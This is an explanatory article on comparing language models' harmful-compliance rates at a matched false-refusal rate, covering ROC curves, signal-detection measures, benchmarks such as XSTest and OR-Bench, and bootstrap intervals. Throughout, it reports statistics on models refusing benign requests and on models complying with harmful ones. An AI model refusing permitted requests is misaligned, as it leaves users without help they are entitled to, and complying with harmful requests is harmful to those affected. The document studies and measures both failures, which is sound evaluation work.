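# Shifting language models to a matched false-refusal rate before comparing harm

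## Why harm is compared at an equal rate of false refusal

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. The trained models still make two kinds of mistakes. One is false refusal. For example, some models have refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program on a computer, apparently because of the word "kill". The other is harmful compliance, such as giving a user a method for killing a person. A model's false-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses, and its harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which it gives the harmful help asked for.

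A model may have a low harmful compliance rate because it is good at telling harmful requests from benign ones, or because it refuses a large share of all requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points to the extreme case of a model that refuses every prompt, which makes it harmless but useless. Ranking models by harmful compliance alone would put that model first.

One remedy is to equalise false refusal before comparing harm. The evaluator adjusts each model's refusal control, meaning any setting that makes it refuse more or less often, until every model refuses the same share of benign requests (the matched rate). The evaluator then compares how often the models comply with harmful requests. No published study appears to have carried out the whole procedure on current commercial models, so the evidence for it comes from studies of its parts.

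### Two models and their raw rates

In an invented example, model A refuses 10% of benign requests and complies with 5% of harmful ones, while model B refuses 2% of benign requests and complies with 12% of harmful ones. For simplicity, every reply to a harmful request is either a refusal or the harmful help, so A refuses 95% of harmful requests and B refuses 88%.

Given 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones, model A gives harmful help 50 times and refuses 100 legitimate requests. Model B gives harmful help 120 times and refuses 20 legitimate requests. The preferable model depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a useless one, and a hospital and a games company might reasonably disagree about that. Which model better distinguishes harmful from legitimate requests is a separate, factual question, and these four rates are not enough to answer it.

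Suppose an evaluator loosens A until it refuses only 2% of benign requests, as B does. A's harmful compliance will presumably rise from 5%, but the raw rates aren't enough to predict how far. If it rises to 8%, A separates harmful from benign requests better than B at that false-refusal rate, but if it rises to 20%, A separates them worse.

A common shortcut is to subtract the false-refusal rate from the correct-refusal rate, which gives 85 points for A and 86 for B. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) ranks 17 models by this difference, and the ranking differs sharply from one based on harm alone. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini refused 96% of harmful prompts, the third-best figure, but it also refused 49% of benign ones and fell to sixteenth place. GPT-4.1 Mini, also from OpenAI, refused 90% of harmful prompts and only about 7% of benign ones, and came first. Subtracting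 the rates is clearly better than counting harm alone, but it treats both errors as equally bad, and a model's score changes when someone adjusts its refusal control. It is still unknown how much harm o4-mini would let through if it refused only 7% of benign prompts.

### Operating points and curves

Each model is a point on a square plot. The horizontal axis is the false-refusal rate, from 0% at the left to 100% at the right. The vertical axis is correct refusal, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, from 0% at the bottom to 100% at the top. A perfect model is in the top left corner. A model that refuses at random is somewhere on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, because it refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often.

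A model's operating point is its pair of rates for false refusal and harmful compliance at a given setting. In the square, A's point lies 10 across and 95 up, and B's lies 2 across and 88 up. As A's refusal control moves gradually from never refusing to always refusing, A's point travels from the bottom left corner to the top right and traces A's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

A model's position on this plot depends on two separate properties. Discriminability (d') is how well its refusals separate harmful from benign requests, and a higher d' means a curve that bows further toward the top left. The criterion (c) sets how readily the model refuses overall, and so where it sits on its curve. A lower criterion means more refusals of both harmful and benign requests. Raw rates give one point per model, and many curves pass through any one point, so inferring the curve requires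 either an assumption about its shape or more measurements at other settings. A matched comparison amounts to drawing a vertical line at the matched false-refusal rate and comparing the heights of the models' curves there.

Models need to be matched because their criteria differ. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) estimated discriminability and the criterion for 13 models under a range of instructions. After setting aside the effects of the instructions, they found that differences between models accounted for about 91% of the variation in discriminability and 94% of the variation in the criterion. The three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, against 850 for the ten open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download), so the commercial estimates are much rougher.

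Successive versions of a model can differ in d', in the criterion, or in both. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, hold back when they should not act. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d' barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the criterion rose by a similar amount, from 0.13 to 0.47, but d' also rose, from 1.37 to 1.78. These figures imply that the newer model in each family held back less often, both when it should have and when it should not have, but only OpenAI's became clearly better at telling the two situations apart.

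### XSTest and OR-Bench

Measuring false refusal requires benign requests that a model might plausibly refuse, because models rarely refuse ordinary questions. Papers in this field repeatedly use two collections of such requests.

For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, innocent meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others set a violent act in a video game or ask about a historical atrocity. The team then edited the safe prompts as lightly as possible to make 200 unsafe ones. In 2023, models' results on XSTest varied widely. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions given before the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and fully complied with none of the unsafe ones. An unguarded model from Mistral fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts and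 complied with most of the unsafe ones. XSTest has since become easy. When Jordan tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, the older false-refusal collections were close to saturated (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*, a larger, machine-written benchmark. They had a lightly restricted open model write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates, they had it rewrite each prompt into five that look harmful but are not. Three other models voted on which rewrites were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 benign prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time had refused, and 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything.

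### Whether real models lie along one trade-off

If all models shared a single ROC curve and differed only in where they sat on it, ranking them by how many harmful requests they refused would give the same order as ranking them by how many benign requests they refused. Cui and colleagues found something close to this. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal of harmful prompts and refusal of the hard benign prompts was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orderings. (An earlier version of the paper, with 25 models, gave 0.878, which later papers still quote.) They concluded that most models trade more false refusals for greater safety.

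Some of their figures show both the pattern and an exception to it:

| Model | Hard benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 release (0301) | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 release (0125) | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.7% | 3.5% |

Between its two releases, GPT-3.5 Turbo came to refuse far fewer benign prompts and answer far more harmful ones, which is consistent with moving along a single trade-off curve. GPT-4 Turbo is off that curve. It happens to have exactly the same false-refusal rate as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the two can be compared without shifting either, and the later GPT-3.5 Turbo accepts about eleven times as many harmful prompts. This comparison needs some caution because GPT-4 Turbo was one of the three models that voted on which prompts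 were benign. But an earlier GPT-4 release that had no vote has similar rates, falsely refusing 12.1% of benign prompts and accepting 7.0% of harmful ones.

A more recent audit seems to contradict the OR-Bench finding. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.032 between false refusal and harmful compliance. They concluded that the two failures are effectively independent, and that a model's refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting how it will handle harmful requests.

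The two coefficients are not directly comparable. Cui and colleagues correlated two refusal rates, so a trade-off produces a positive coefficient, while Al Hasan and Biswas correlated false refusal with compliance, so the same trade-off would produce a negative one. In the audit's terms, the disagreement is between roughly −0.89 and −0.03.

Much of that gap comes from one model. Airavata, built for Indian languages, refused 40.7% of the benign OR-Bench prompts in the audit, while no other model reached 12%, and it still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. The audit used a Pearson correlation, which a single outlier can change substantially. Leaving Airavata out of the published OR-Bench rates changes the coefficient to about −0.40. Keeping Airavata but correlating the models' ranks, as Cui and colleagues did, gives about −0.3. With so few models, neither value is firmly distinguishable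 from zero, though both have the same sign as the OR-Bench result.

The choice of benign prompts probably matters too. Cui and colleagues used the hard subset, on which false refusal ran from 3% to nearly 100%. They chose those prompts because leading models had refused them, and they acknowledge that this amplifies the rates. The audit's narrow error margins suggest that it used the full set of 80,000, where most models refuse very little, so there is less variation between models and a correlation is harder to detect. A false-refusal rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same models refused 6% of OR-Bench on average and 40% of the paper's own benign prompts.

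The studies also measured harm differently. Cui and colleagues counted a harmful prompt as accepted when the model did not refuse it. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only replies with unsafe content, so they did not count a reply that engaged with a harmful prompt but steered it somewhere safe. Their measure is closer to what harmful compliance ought to mean, but it is harder to apply consistently. They had two language models judge every reply. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' false-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Noise of that size weakens any correlation. Five of the 21 models also scored exactly zero for harmful compliance on OR-Bench, so their rates could not fall further however much more they refused.

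The choice of models may explain the most. The OR-Bench group relied heavily on commercial products and their successive versions, most of them from developers with large safety efforts. The audit had no commercial models, and it mixed well-known open families with small regional ones whose safety training seems to have been uneven. Models differ in criterion, and one that refuses more readily makes more false refusals but complies with fewer harmful requests. They also differ in discriminability, and one that cannot tell the requests apart makes more of both errors. If a group varies a lot in both criterion and discriminability, the correlation between the two error rates can easily be near zero, even though each model still trades one error for the other when someone adjusts its refusal control. Röttger and colleagues saw this trade-off within a single model. When they added a safety-minded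 system prompt to Mistral's model, full refusal rose from 23.5% to 87.5% on unsafe prompts and from 0.8% to 9.6% on safe ones.

The near-zero correlation changes what we should expect matching to show, but it is not a reason to skip matching. If most models lie near one curve, differences in harmful compliance rates mostly reflect how readily each model refuses, so matching should shrink most of those differences. If models are scattered across many curves, large differences should remain after matching, and some rankings will change.

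Two models need matching when one has the lower false-refusal rate and the other complies with a smaller share of harmful prompts. In the audit's OR-Bench results, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of benign prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and complied with 0.30%. Qwen is lower on both rates, and making it refuse more should not make it comply with more harmful prompts, so it would also be ahead at Llama's false-refusal rate. The difference in harmful compliance is within sampling error, but the difference in false refusal is not. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of benign prompts but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones, so it cannot be ordered against Llama-3-8B without matching.

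Developers' reports on 2026 models include some comparisons that need matching and some that don't. OpenAI's September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on both unsafe and harmless requests, which can be interpreted without matching. Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. Sonnet 5 may have become better at recognising attacks, or only more likely to refuse in general, and we can't tell which from those two results.

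## How a matched comparison is calculated

ROC curves were first used to judge radar detection and later spread to psychology, medicine and machine learning, so most of the mathematics of matching is older than language models. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett give the vertical-line rule for software that raises alarms, such as fraud detectors. If the false-alarm rate has a ceiling, the best system is the one whose ROC curve is highest at that ceiling. For a language model, a refusal is an alarm, and a refusal of a benign request is a false alarm.

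In practice the comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the matched rate, for example 2% of a named set of benign prompts.
2. Sweep each model's refusal control. Run the model on a calibration set of benign prompts at several settings, from lax to strict, and record the false-refusal rate at each.
3. Pick the setting whose rate equals the target. If there isn't one, take the nearest settings on either side and interpolate.
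4. Run the model at that setting on benign prompts that played no part in the sweep, and check that the rate holds.
5. Run the model at that setting on a separate set of harmful prompts, and record its harmful compliance rate.

False-refusal rates depend on the prompts, so the target in step 1 has to be defined on a named prompt set. Jordan's six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject. A target of 10% would therefore mean making every model stricter on XSTest and looser on FalseReject.

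Using more than one target is also worthwhile. Provost and Fawcett plot three classifiers under three ceilings, and a different classifier performs best under each. The models' false-refusal rates as sold are natural choices. In the invented example, where model A refuses 10% of benign requests and model B refuses 2%, a 2% target moves only A and leaves B at its ordinary setting, while a 10% target moves only B.

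Step 4 is needed because an evaluator who tries twenty settings and keeps the one that measured 2% will sometimes have kept a setting whose true rate is 1% or 3%. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, ran into a similar problem when they adjusted how readily models call a software tool. They added a fixed vector to each model's internal activations and chose its strength. On the model phi-4, the resulting shift was small, and it did not hold up when they chose the strength on one half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half. The harmful prompts in step 5 also need to be kept out of the choice of setting, because if the evaluator looks at harmful compliance while choosing, the chosen setting will tend to look safer than it is.

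The number of runs step 2 requires depends on the control. If the control is a threshold on a score, such as the probability of a trained refusal token, the evaluator can score every prompt in one run and calculate the rates at any threshold afterwards. If it is a system prompt, the evaluator has to run the model again for each wording.

### Calculating a curve from one operating point

Some evaluators have only one operating point per model and want to estimate the rest of the curve. H is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and FA is the share of benign requests it refuses. The calculations below treat harmful compliance as 1 − H, which is exact in the invented example. Real models also give replies that are neither refusals nor harmful help, so in a real test step 5 should count harmful replies directly.

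Signal detection theory pictures each request as having a score for how harmful it appears to the model. The scores of benign requests form one bell curve, the scores of harmful requests form another further to the right, and the model refuses everything above a threshold. Discriminability is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. In their 13-model study of system prompts, Gupta and Tanwisuth use the standard formulas:

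d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(2%) is −2.054. The reverse function, Φ, converts standard deviations back into a share. Rearranging the formula for d' gives the model's whole ROC curve:

H = Φ(z(FA) + d')

Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones, so its d' is 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Model B refuses 88% and 2%, so its d' is 1.175 + 2.054, or about 3.23. A's criterion is −0.18, slightly on the strict side of the midpoint, and B's is 0.44, well on the lax side.

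Adding A's d' to z(2%) gives 0.873, and Φ(0.873) is about 81%, so at a 2% false-refusal rate A would refuse about 81% of harmful requests and comply with about 19%. B complies with 12% at the same rate. At a 10% false-refusal rate, B would refuse Φ(1.947), or 97.4%, of harmful requests and comply with about 2.6%, compared with 5% for A. On this calculation, B complies with fewer harmful requests at both false-refusal rates, and A's raw rate of harm was lower only because A refused more requests of both kinds, harmful and harmless.

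The formulas can't be used when a model refuses none or all of the prompts in a set, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore apply the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. A model that refuses none of 250 benign prompts then has a false-refusal rate of 0.5/251, or 0.2%. If it refuses none of 1,000, the corrected rate is 0.05% and d' is about 0.4 higher. Values of d' for models with almost no false refusals thus depend partly on the number of benign prompts.

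The curve's slope at each point is how many points of correct refusal the model gains for one extra point of false refusal. The slope is about 4.1 at B's operating point and about 0.6 at A's. Provost and Fawcett show that a setting is the best on its curve when the slope equals the weight given to a false refusal times the share of benign requests, divided by the weight given to a harmful answer times the share of harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, B's setting is the best on its curve only if a harmful answer is judged about 240 times as bad as a false refusal. Few evaluators could defend a figure like that, and comparing models at a matched rate doesn't require one.

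### When harmful requests vary more than benign ones

The curve for A assumed that the two bell curves have equal width. That may be wrong for refusals. Some harmful requests are blatant and others look almost like ordinary questions, so their scores could easily be more spread out than those of benign requests. If both sets of scores are still bell-shaped, plotting z(H) against z(FA) still gives a straight line, but the slope of the line is no longer 1:

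z(H) = a + b·z(FA)

The slope b is the standard deviation of the benign scores divided by that of the harmful scores. If b is 0.6 for A, a must be about 2.41 for the line to pass through A's measured point. At 2% false refusal, z(H) is then 2.41 − 0.6 × 2.054, or 1.18, and A complies with about 12% of harmful requests instead of 19%. B also complies with 12%, so the two models now tie, even though the measured rates have not changed. If B's line also has a slope of 0.6, its a is also about 2.41, and the two models lie on practically the same curve, with B refusing less.

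The equal-variance formula would hide this. Along A's line, d' is 2.93 at a false-refusal rate of 10% and 3.24 at 2%, so the same model appears to discriminate better only because it refuses less. Psychologists know this problem well. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) describe an observer with a true sensitivity of 1.18 who gets a d' of 1.33 when reluctant to report a signal and 0.67 when quick to report one. They also point out that a single pair of rates contains no information about the ratio of the two spreads. For that reason, *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* advises against using d' from one point to compare conditions.

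More data does not correct the error. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had identical sensitivity and differed only in bias. It covered 1,962 scenarios with 10,000 simulated experiments each. A sound measure should find a false difference in about 5% of experiments. When the spreads were unequal, d' found one more often, and its error rate rose with the number of participants, because a larger sample makes a biased estimate look more certain. Subtracting one rate from the other, as the chain-of-thought study did to rank 17 models, was also unreliable. The result stays constant only if each extra point of false refusal comes with exactly one extra point of correct refusal.

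The measure that did well when both sets of scores were bell-shaped was d_a, which includes the slope:

d_a = √(2/(1 + b²)) · [z(H) − b·z(FA)]

With a slope of 0.6, d_a is 2.93 for A and 2.92 for B. But the slope has to be estimated from measurements, and Levi and colleagues required at least three operating points per condition to do so. Assuming a slope of 0.8, the usual average for human memory, worked only where the true slope was exactly 0.8.

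*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) provides evidence about such slopes in three small language models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The signal was a correct answer, and the score was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Cacioli tested how well this score separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

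The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, with a reported range of 0.52 to 0.84. The two instruction-tuned models had the lowest slopes. With slopes in that range, A's line gives harmful compliance of 11% to 16% at 2% false refusal, compared with 19% under equal variance. A would be slightly ahead of B at 11% and clearly behind at 16%.

These slopes may not apply to refusal, because confidence in a factual answer is different from the apparent harmfulness of a request. Fluent wording also raises the score, even when the answer is wrong, and the automatic marking missed about 30% of correct answers. Still, the results make equal variance a poor default for language models. An evaluator who measures A at or near 2% doesn't have to assume any slope, which is the main reason to prefer a sweep to extrapolation from one point. The straight-line formula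 is useful for interpolating between two measured settings that are close together, where a wrong slope causes little error.

Cacioli also tested whether changing the temperature only shifts the criterion, and found that it does not. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved, but the area under the ROC curve also grew by 0.07 to 0.15, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers also got worse, with the base model's accuracy on one question set falling from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes which answer the model writes as well as the confidence attached to it, so the points at different temperatures do not belong to one curve. On one of the question sets, the slope also changed with temperature for two of the three models. Temperature is therefore a poor refusal control in a matched comparison and should stay fixed throughout the sweep.

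### Random refusal as a baseline

So far the calculations have assumed that a stricter setting makes a model refuse the more harmful-looking requests first. Suppose instead that a program in front of model B refuses requests at random. To raise B's false-refusal rate from 2% to 10%, the program must refuse about 8.2% of the requests that B would have answered, whether harmful or harmless. B's harmful compliance therefore falls only from 12% to about 11%. Model A now does much better, complying with 5% of harmful requests at the same false-refusal rate.

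Random loosening leads to far more harmful compliance, because the program would have to overturn four in five of A's refusals to lower A's false-refusal rate from 10% to 2%. A would then comply with 81% of harmful requests. The table gives both models' harmful compliance rates under each assumption.

| How refusals change | A at 2% | B at 2% | A at 10% | B at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along an equal-variance curve | 19% | 12% | 5% | 2.6% |
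| Along a line with slope 0.6 | 12% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| At random | 81% | 12% | 5% | 11% |

Whether B is ahead, level or behind at a 10% false-refusal rate depends on how its refusals respond to the control. A matched comparison therefore tests a model together with its control, and a poor control can make a model look bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones even when it is good at it. If one model has a good control and the other a poor one, the comparison may mostly reflect that difference.

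Random refusal is a baseline for checking a control that makes a model stricter. Refusing a random share of the requests a model would otherwise answer moves it along a straight line on the ROC plot, from its starting point to the top right corner, where it refuses everything. The control should produce points clearly above that line. Points on the line mean that the extra refusals are no better targeted at harmful requests than random ones, and points below it mean that they fall disproportionately on benign requests.

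Real controls, such as system prompts, can reduce a model's sensitivity, measured by d_a. When Cacioli gave the two instruction-tuned models a system prompt urging caution, they declined to answer 8% to 11% of the factual questions, but d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25 and the criterion barely moved. Cacioli suggests that the prompt disrupted the models' processing instead of cleanly shifting the criterion.

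### Controls that move in steps

Some controls cannot reach the target rate exactly. For example, a set of system prompts might give false-refusal rates of 1% and 4% with nothing in between. The evaluator can still reach a target of 2% by applying the stricter prompt to a random third of requests and the laxer prompt to the rest. The average false-refusal rate is then two thirds of 1% plus one third of 4%, which is 2%. Provost and Fawcett prove that choosing at random between two classifiers, with suitable weights, can reach any point on the straight line joining them. The weight on the stricter setting is the difference between the target rate and the laxer setting's rate, divided by the difference between the two settings' rates.

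In an evaluation, the evaluator can run every prompt at both settings and take the weighted average of the rates, which avoids the noise that tossing the coin would add.

Mixing two settings usually makes a model look worse than a finer control would, because ROC curves tend to bow above the straight line between two of their points. On B's equal-variance curve, harmful compliance is about 18.3% at a false-refusal rate of 1% and 7.0% at 4%. Mixing these settings to reach 2% gives harmful compliance of about 14.5%, compared with 12% for B at a single 2% setting. With settings at 1.5% and 2.5%, the difference is less than half a percentage point. A model with a coarse control is therefore at a disadvantage when compared with one that has a fine control, so the sweep should have closely spaced settings around the target.

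### Sampling error in the match

A false-refusal rate is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts. If a model refuses 5% of them, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±2.7 percentage points. Two models with a measured rate of 5% could easily have true rates of 3% and 7%.

An error in matching changes the harm figure by the size of the error multiplied by the slope of the ROC curve. Near B's operating point the slope is about 4, so a one-point mismatch in false refusal changes measured harmful compliance by about four points. Undershooting the target false-refusal rate changes the figure more than overshooting it by the same amount. On B's equal-variance curve, an evaluator who aims for 2% but gets 1% will measure harmful compliance of about 18%, and one who gets 3% will measure about 9%.

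For a rough calculation, add the two sources of variance:

variance of matched harm ≈ H(1 − H)/n_harmful + slope² × FA(1 − FA)/n_benign

With 600 harmful prompts and no matching error, an estimated harm rate of 12% has an interval of about ±2.6 points. Matching at a 2% false-refusal rate on 250 benign prompts widens the interval to about ±7.6 points, which is more than the gap between A and B under equal variance. With 3,000 benign prompts, the interval is about ±3.3 points. Adding benign prompts therefore helps much more here than adding harmful ones.

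At a higher target, a mismatch in false-refusal rates affects harm less because the curve is flatter there. At A's point, where the model refuses 10% of benign requests, a one-point mismatch changes harm by only about 0.6 points. But few people would choose to use a model that refuses a tenth of their legitimate requests, so the more precise comparison may be less relevant.

The bootstrap handles all this without assuming the shape of the curve. It treats the available prompts as a stand-in for all possible prompts and repeatedly draws new samples from them, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) describes a version for comparing two ROC curves at a fixed false-alarm rate. For language models, the evaluator draws a new sample of benign prompts and a new sample of harmful ones, each the same size as the original. The evaluator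 then finds each model's matched setting again using the new benign sample, measures harmful compliance at those settings on the new harmful sample, and records the difference between the models. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The settings must be found again each time because the matching error affects the result, and the interval would leave it out if the evaluator kept the settings fixed and resampled only the harmful prompts.

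The resampled benign prompts will sometimes select a neighbouring setting, so for step 5 the evaluator also needs harm results for the settings around the chosen one. All models should answer the same prompts, so that if a prompt is unusually hard for every model, its effect partly cancels in the difference between models.

Robin and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a medical example. They tested how well a neurological score identified which of 141 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage would fare badly. At a fixed cut-off, the interval for the share of poor outcomes correctly identified ran from 26.0% to 54.0%. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, it ran from 32.8% to 68.8%, which is 8 points wider. Part of the difference arises because the cut-off and the 10% rate are at different places on the curve. But they warn that it is wrong to report the interval for correct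 identifications at a cut-off without the matching interval for false alarms.

The same model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, which adds further noise. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) run each prompt several times and estimate its refusal probability separately. With a uniform prior, which treats every probability as equally likely beforehand, three refusals in five runs give a Beta(4, 3) distribution, with an average of 57% and a wide spread. Repeatedly drawing a value from each prompt's distribution and averaging across prompts gives a range for the benchmark's overall refusal rate.

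How much this matters depends on how many prompts are near the threshold. When Kher and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the model behaved consistently on nearly all of them. Jordan started with 7,664 prompts and ended with between 9 and 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A small change to the refusal control is most likely to change the model's response to these prompts, so repetition is most useful there. Repeating runs shows more precisely how a model treats the prompts tested, but learning how it treats similar ones still requires a larger set of prompts.

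If the held-out rate in step 4 misses slightly, the evaluator should not keep adjusting the control until it hits the target, because that would turn the held-out prompts into calibration prompts. It is better to report the achieved rate and widen the interval to account for the miss.

### Models that cannot reach the same rate

Sometimes no setting brings two models to the same false-refusal rate. Jordan found that a provider-side classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard benign prompts before Claude Opus 5 could complete a reply, and that the model itself refused a further 6.2%. An outsider who can change only the system prompt presumably can't bring the total below about 17%. The other models would have to become stricter to match it, and the controls on some of them may not raise their rates enough.

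Two models can sometimes be ranked even when their false-refusal ranges don't overlap. Suppose model C cannot go below 6% false refusal, where it complies with 9% of harmful requests, and model D cannot go above 3%, where it complies with 8%. Refusing additional requests at random would raise D's false-refusal rate to 6% and lower its harmful compliance to about 7.8%. D is therefore ahead at 6% even with this crude control. If D instead complied with 15% of harmful requests at its strictest setting, random refusal would lower that only to about 14.5%. A better control might lower it much further, so the comparison would be undecided, and the evaluator should report both measured ranges without extending either curve by formula.

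Another option is to match the models on harmful compliance and compare their false-refusal rates. Their harmful compliance rates may overlap even where their false-refusal rates do not. If A and B were both held to 5% harmful compliance on the equal-variance curves, A would refuse 10% of benign requests and B about 5.7%. This answers the slightly different question of how much usefulness each model loses for the same level of safety.

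Where the ranges overlap only in part, the evaluator can compare the area under each curve over the shared range, which averages the matched comparison over many targets. The result can depend on which range is chosen. In the haemorrhage study, Robin and colleagues compared the neurological score with a protein measured in the blood. Where false alarms were below 10%, the areas were 3.1% and 3.0% out of a possible 10%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Where each test detected at least 90% of the patients who fared badly, the areas were 4.3% and 1.4%, and the neurological score was clearly better. An evaluator of language models should therefore choose the range before looking at harm results.

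## How the benign prompts and the definition of refusal affect the match

Even if nobody touches a refusal control, a different set of benign prompts or a different definition of refusal can undo a match.

### Models that match on one set and not on another

In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, three open models, Baichuan2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Jais-7B, happen to have the same false-refusal rate on XSTest, 4.89%. (Every XSTest rate in the audit is a multiple of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, each model refused 22 safe prompts, or 8.8%, and the three still match.) But the three differ on the benign prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about ethnic, religious and other social groups. Baichuan2 refused 23.1% of these benign prompts, Gemma 5.5% and Jais 31.4%.

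The benign set also affects how to read the harm results. On OR-Bench's harmful prompts, Baichuan2 complied with 13.5%, Jais with 14.9% and Gemma with none. An evaluator who uses XSTest as the benign set can compare those figures directly, because the models' false-refusal rates already match. With ToxiGen, matching is unnecessary because Gemma has the lowest rates of both false refusal and harmful compliance. But on OR-Bench's benign prompts, Gemma refused the most, at 7.9% against 5.6% for Baichuan2 and 3.1% for Jais. Gemma might then comply with fewer harmful prompts partly because it refuses more readily, and the evaluator would have to shift a model to find out how much this matters.

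Zhang and colleagues, who built FalseReject, ran eight models on several benign sets, including PHTest, a set of about 3,300 machine-written prompts. Three of the models show how far the sets can disagree (all figures are percentages refused):

| Model | XSTest | PHTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 48.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 22.8 |
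| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 31.5 |

The first two models' refusal rates match on XSTest but are 25 points apart on FalseReject. For the two Llama models, the direction of the adjustment depends on the prompt set. The 70B model refuses more on XSTest, so the evaluator would loosen it or tighten the 8B model. The 8B model refuses more on FalseReject, so the evaluator would instead loosen the 8B model or tighten the 70B model.

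Models with similar overall refusal rates often refuse different prompts. On FalseReject, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. These overlaps imply that the two models refused roughly the same number of prompts, but that about a third of GPT-4.5's refusals and about a quarter of Claude's were of prompts the other model answered. Their refusal rates would differ more on a sample with more prompts of the kind that only one of them refuses.

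The false-refusal rate depends partly on the subject of the prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, reports average false-refusal rates of 16.3% for benign prompts about hate and discrimination, 13.3% for sensitive history and politics, and 3.3% for illegal activities. An evaluator could therefore raise the average rate several times over just by choosing different topics. Individual models also have their own topics that they refuse unusually often. In the audit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's benign prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mention Jewish people.

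*SSP-Bench* also compared XSTest with its own newly generated benign prompts and found a rank correlation of −0.163, which is close to zero. XSTest's near-saturation may be one reason, but a match on XSTest is still weak evidence of a match on other benign prompts.

### Ordinary requests and requests that look dangerous

The benign set could also be a sample of ordinary requests, most of which do not look dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) shows how different the result can be. It tests several defences on diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in many positions at once instead of writing one word after another. Two of the defences change the prompt. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave safely, and RPO adds a string of text that an algorithm has optimised to resist misuse.

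Two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, barely changed how often LLaDA-8B refused ordinary tasks, but they made it refuse safe XSTest prompts much more often. Without a defence, the model refused none of 540 ordinary tasks, made up of 180 science questions, 180 mathematics problems and 180 programming exercises. It refused five (0.93%) with Self-Reminder and one (0.19%) with RPO, so someone who matched the three versions on these tasks would have considered them equal to within one percentage point. On 180 safe XSTest prompts, however, the refusal rate rose from 12.22% without a defence to 20.56% with Self-Reminder and 28.33% with RPO.

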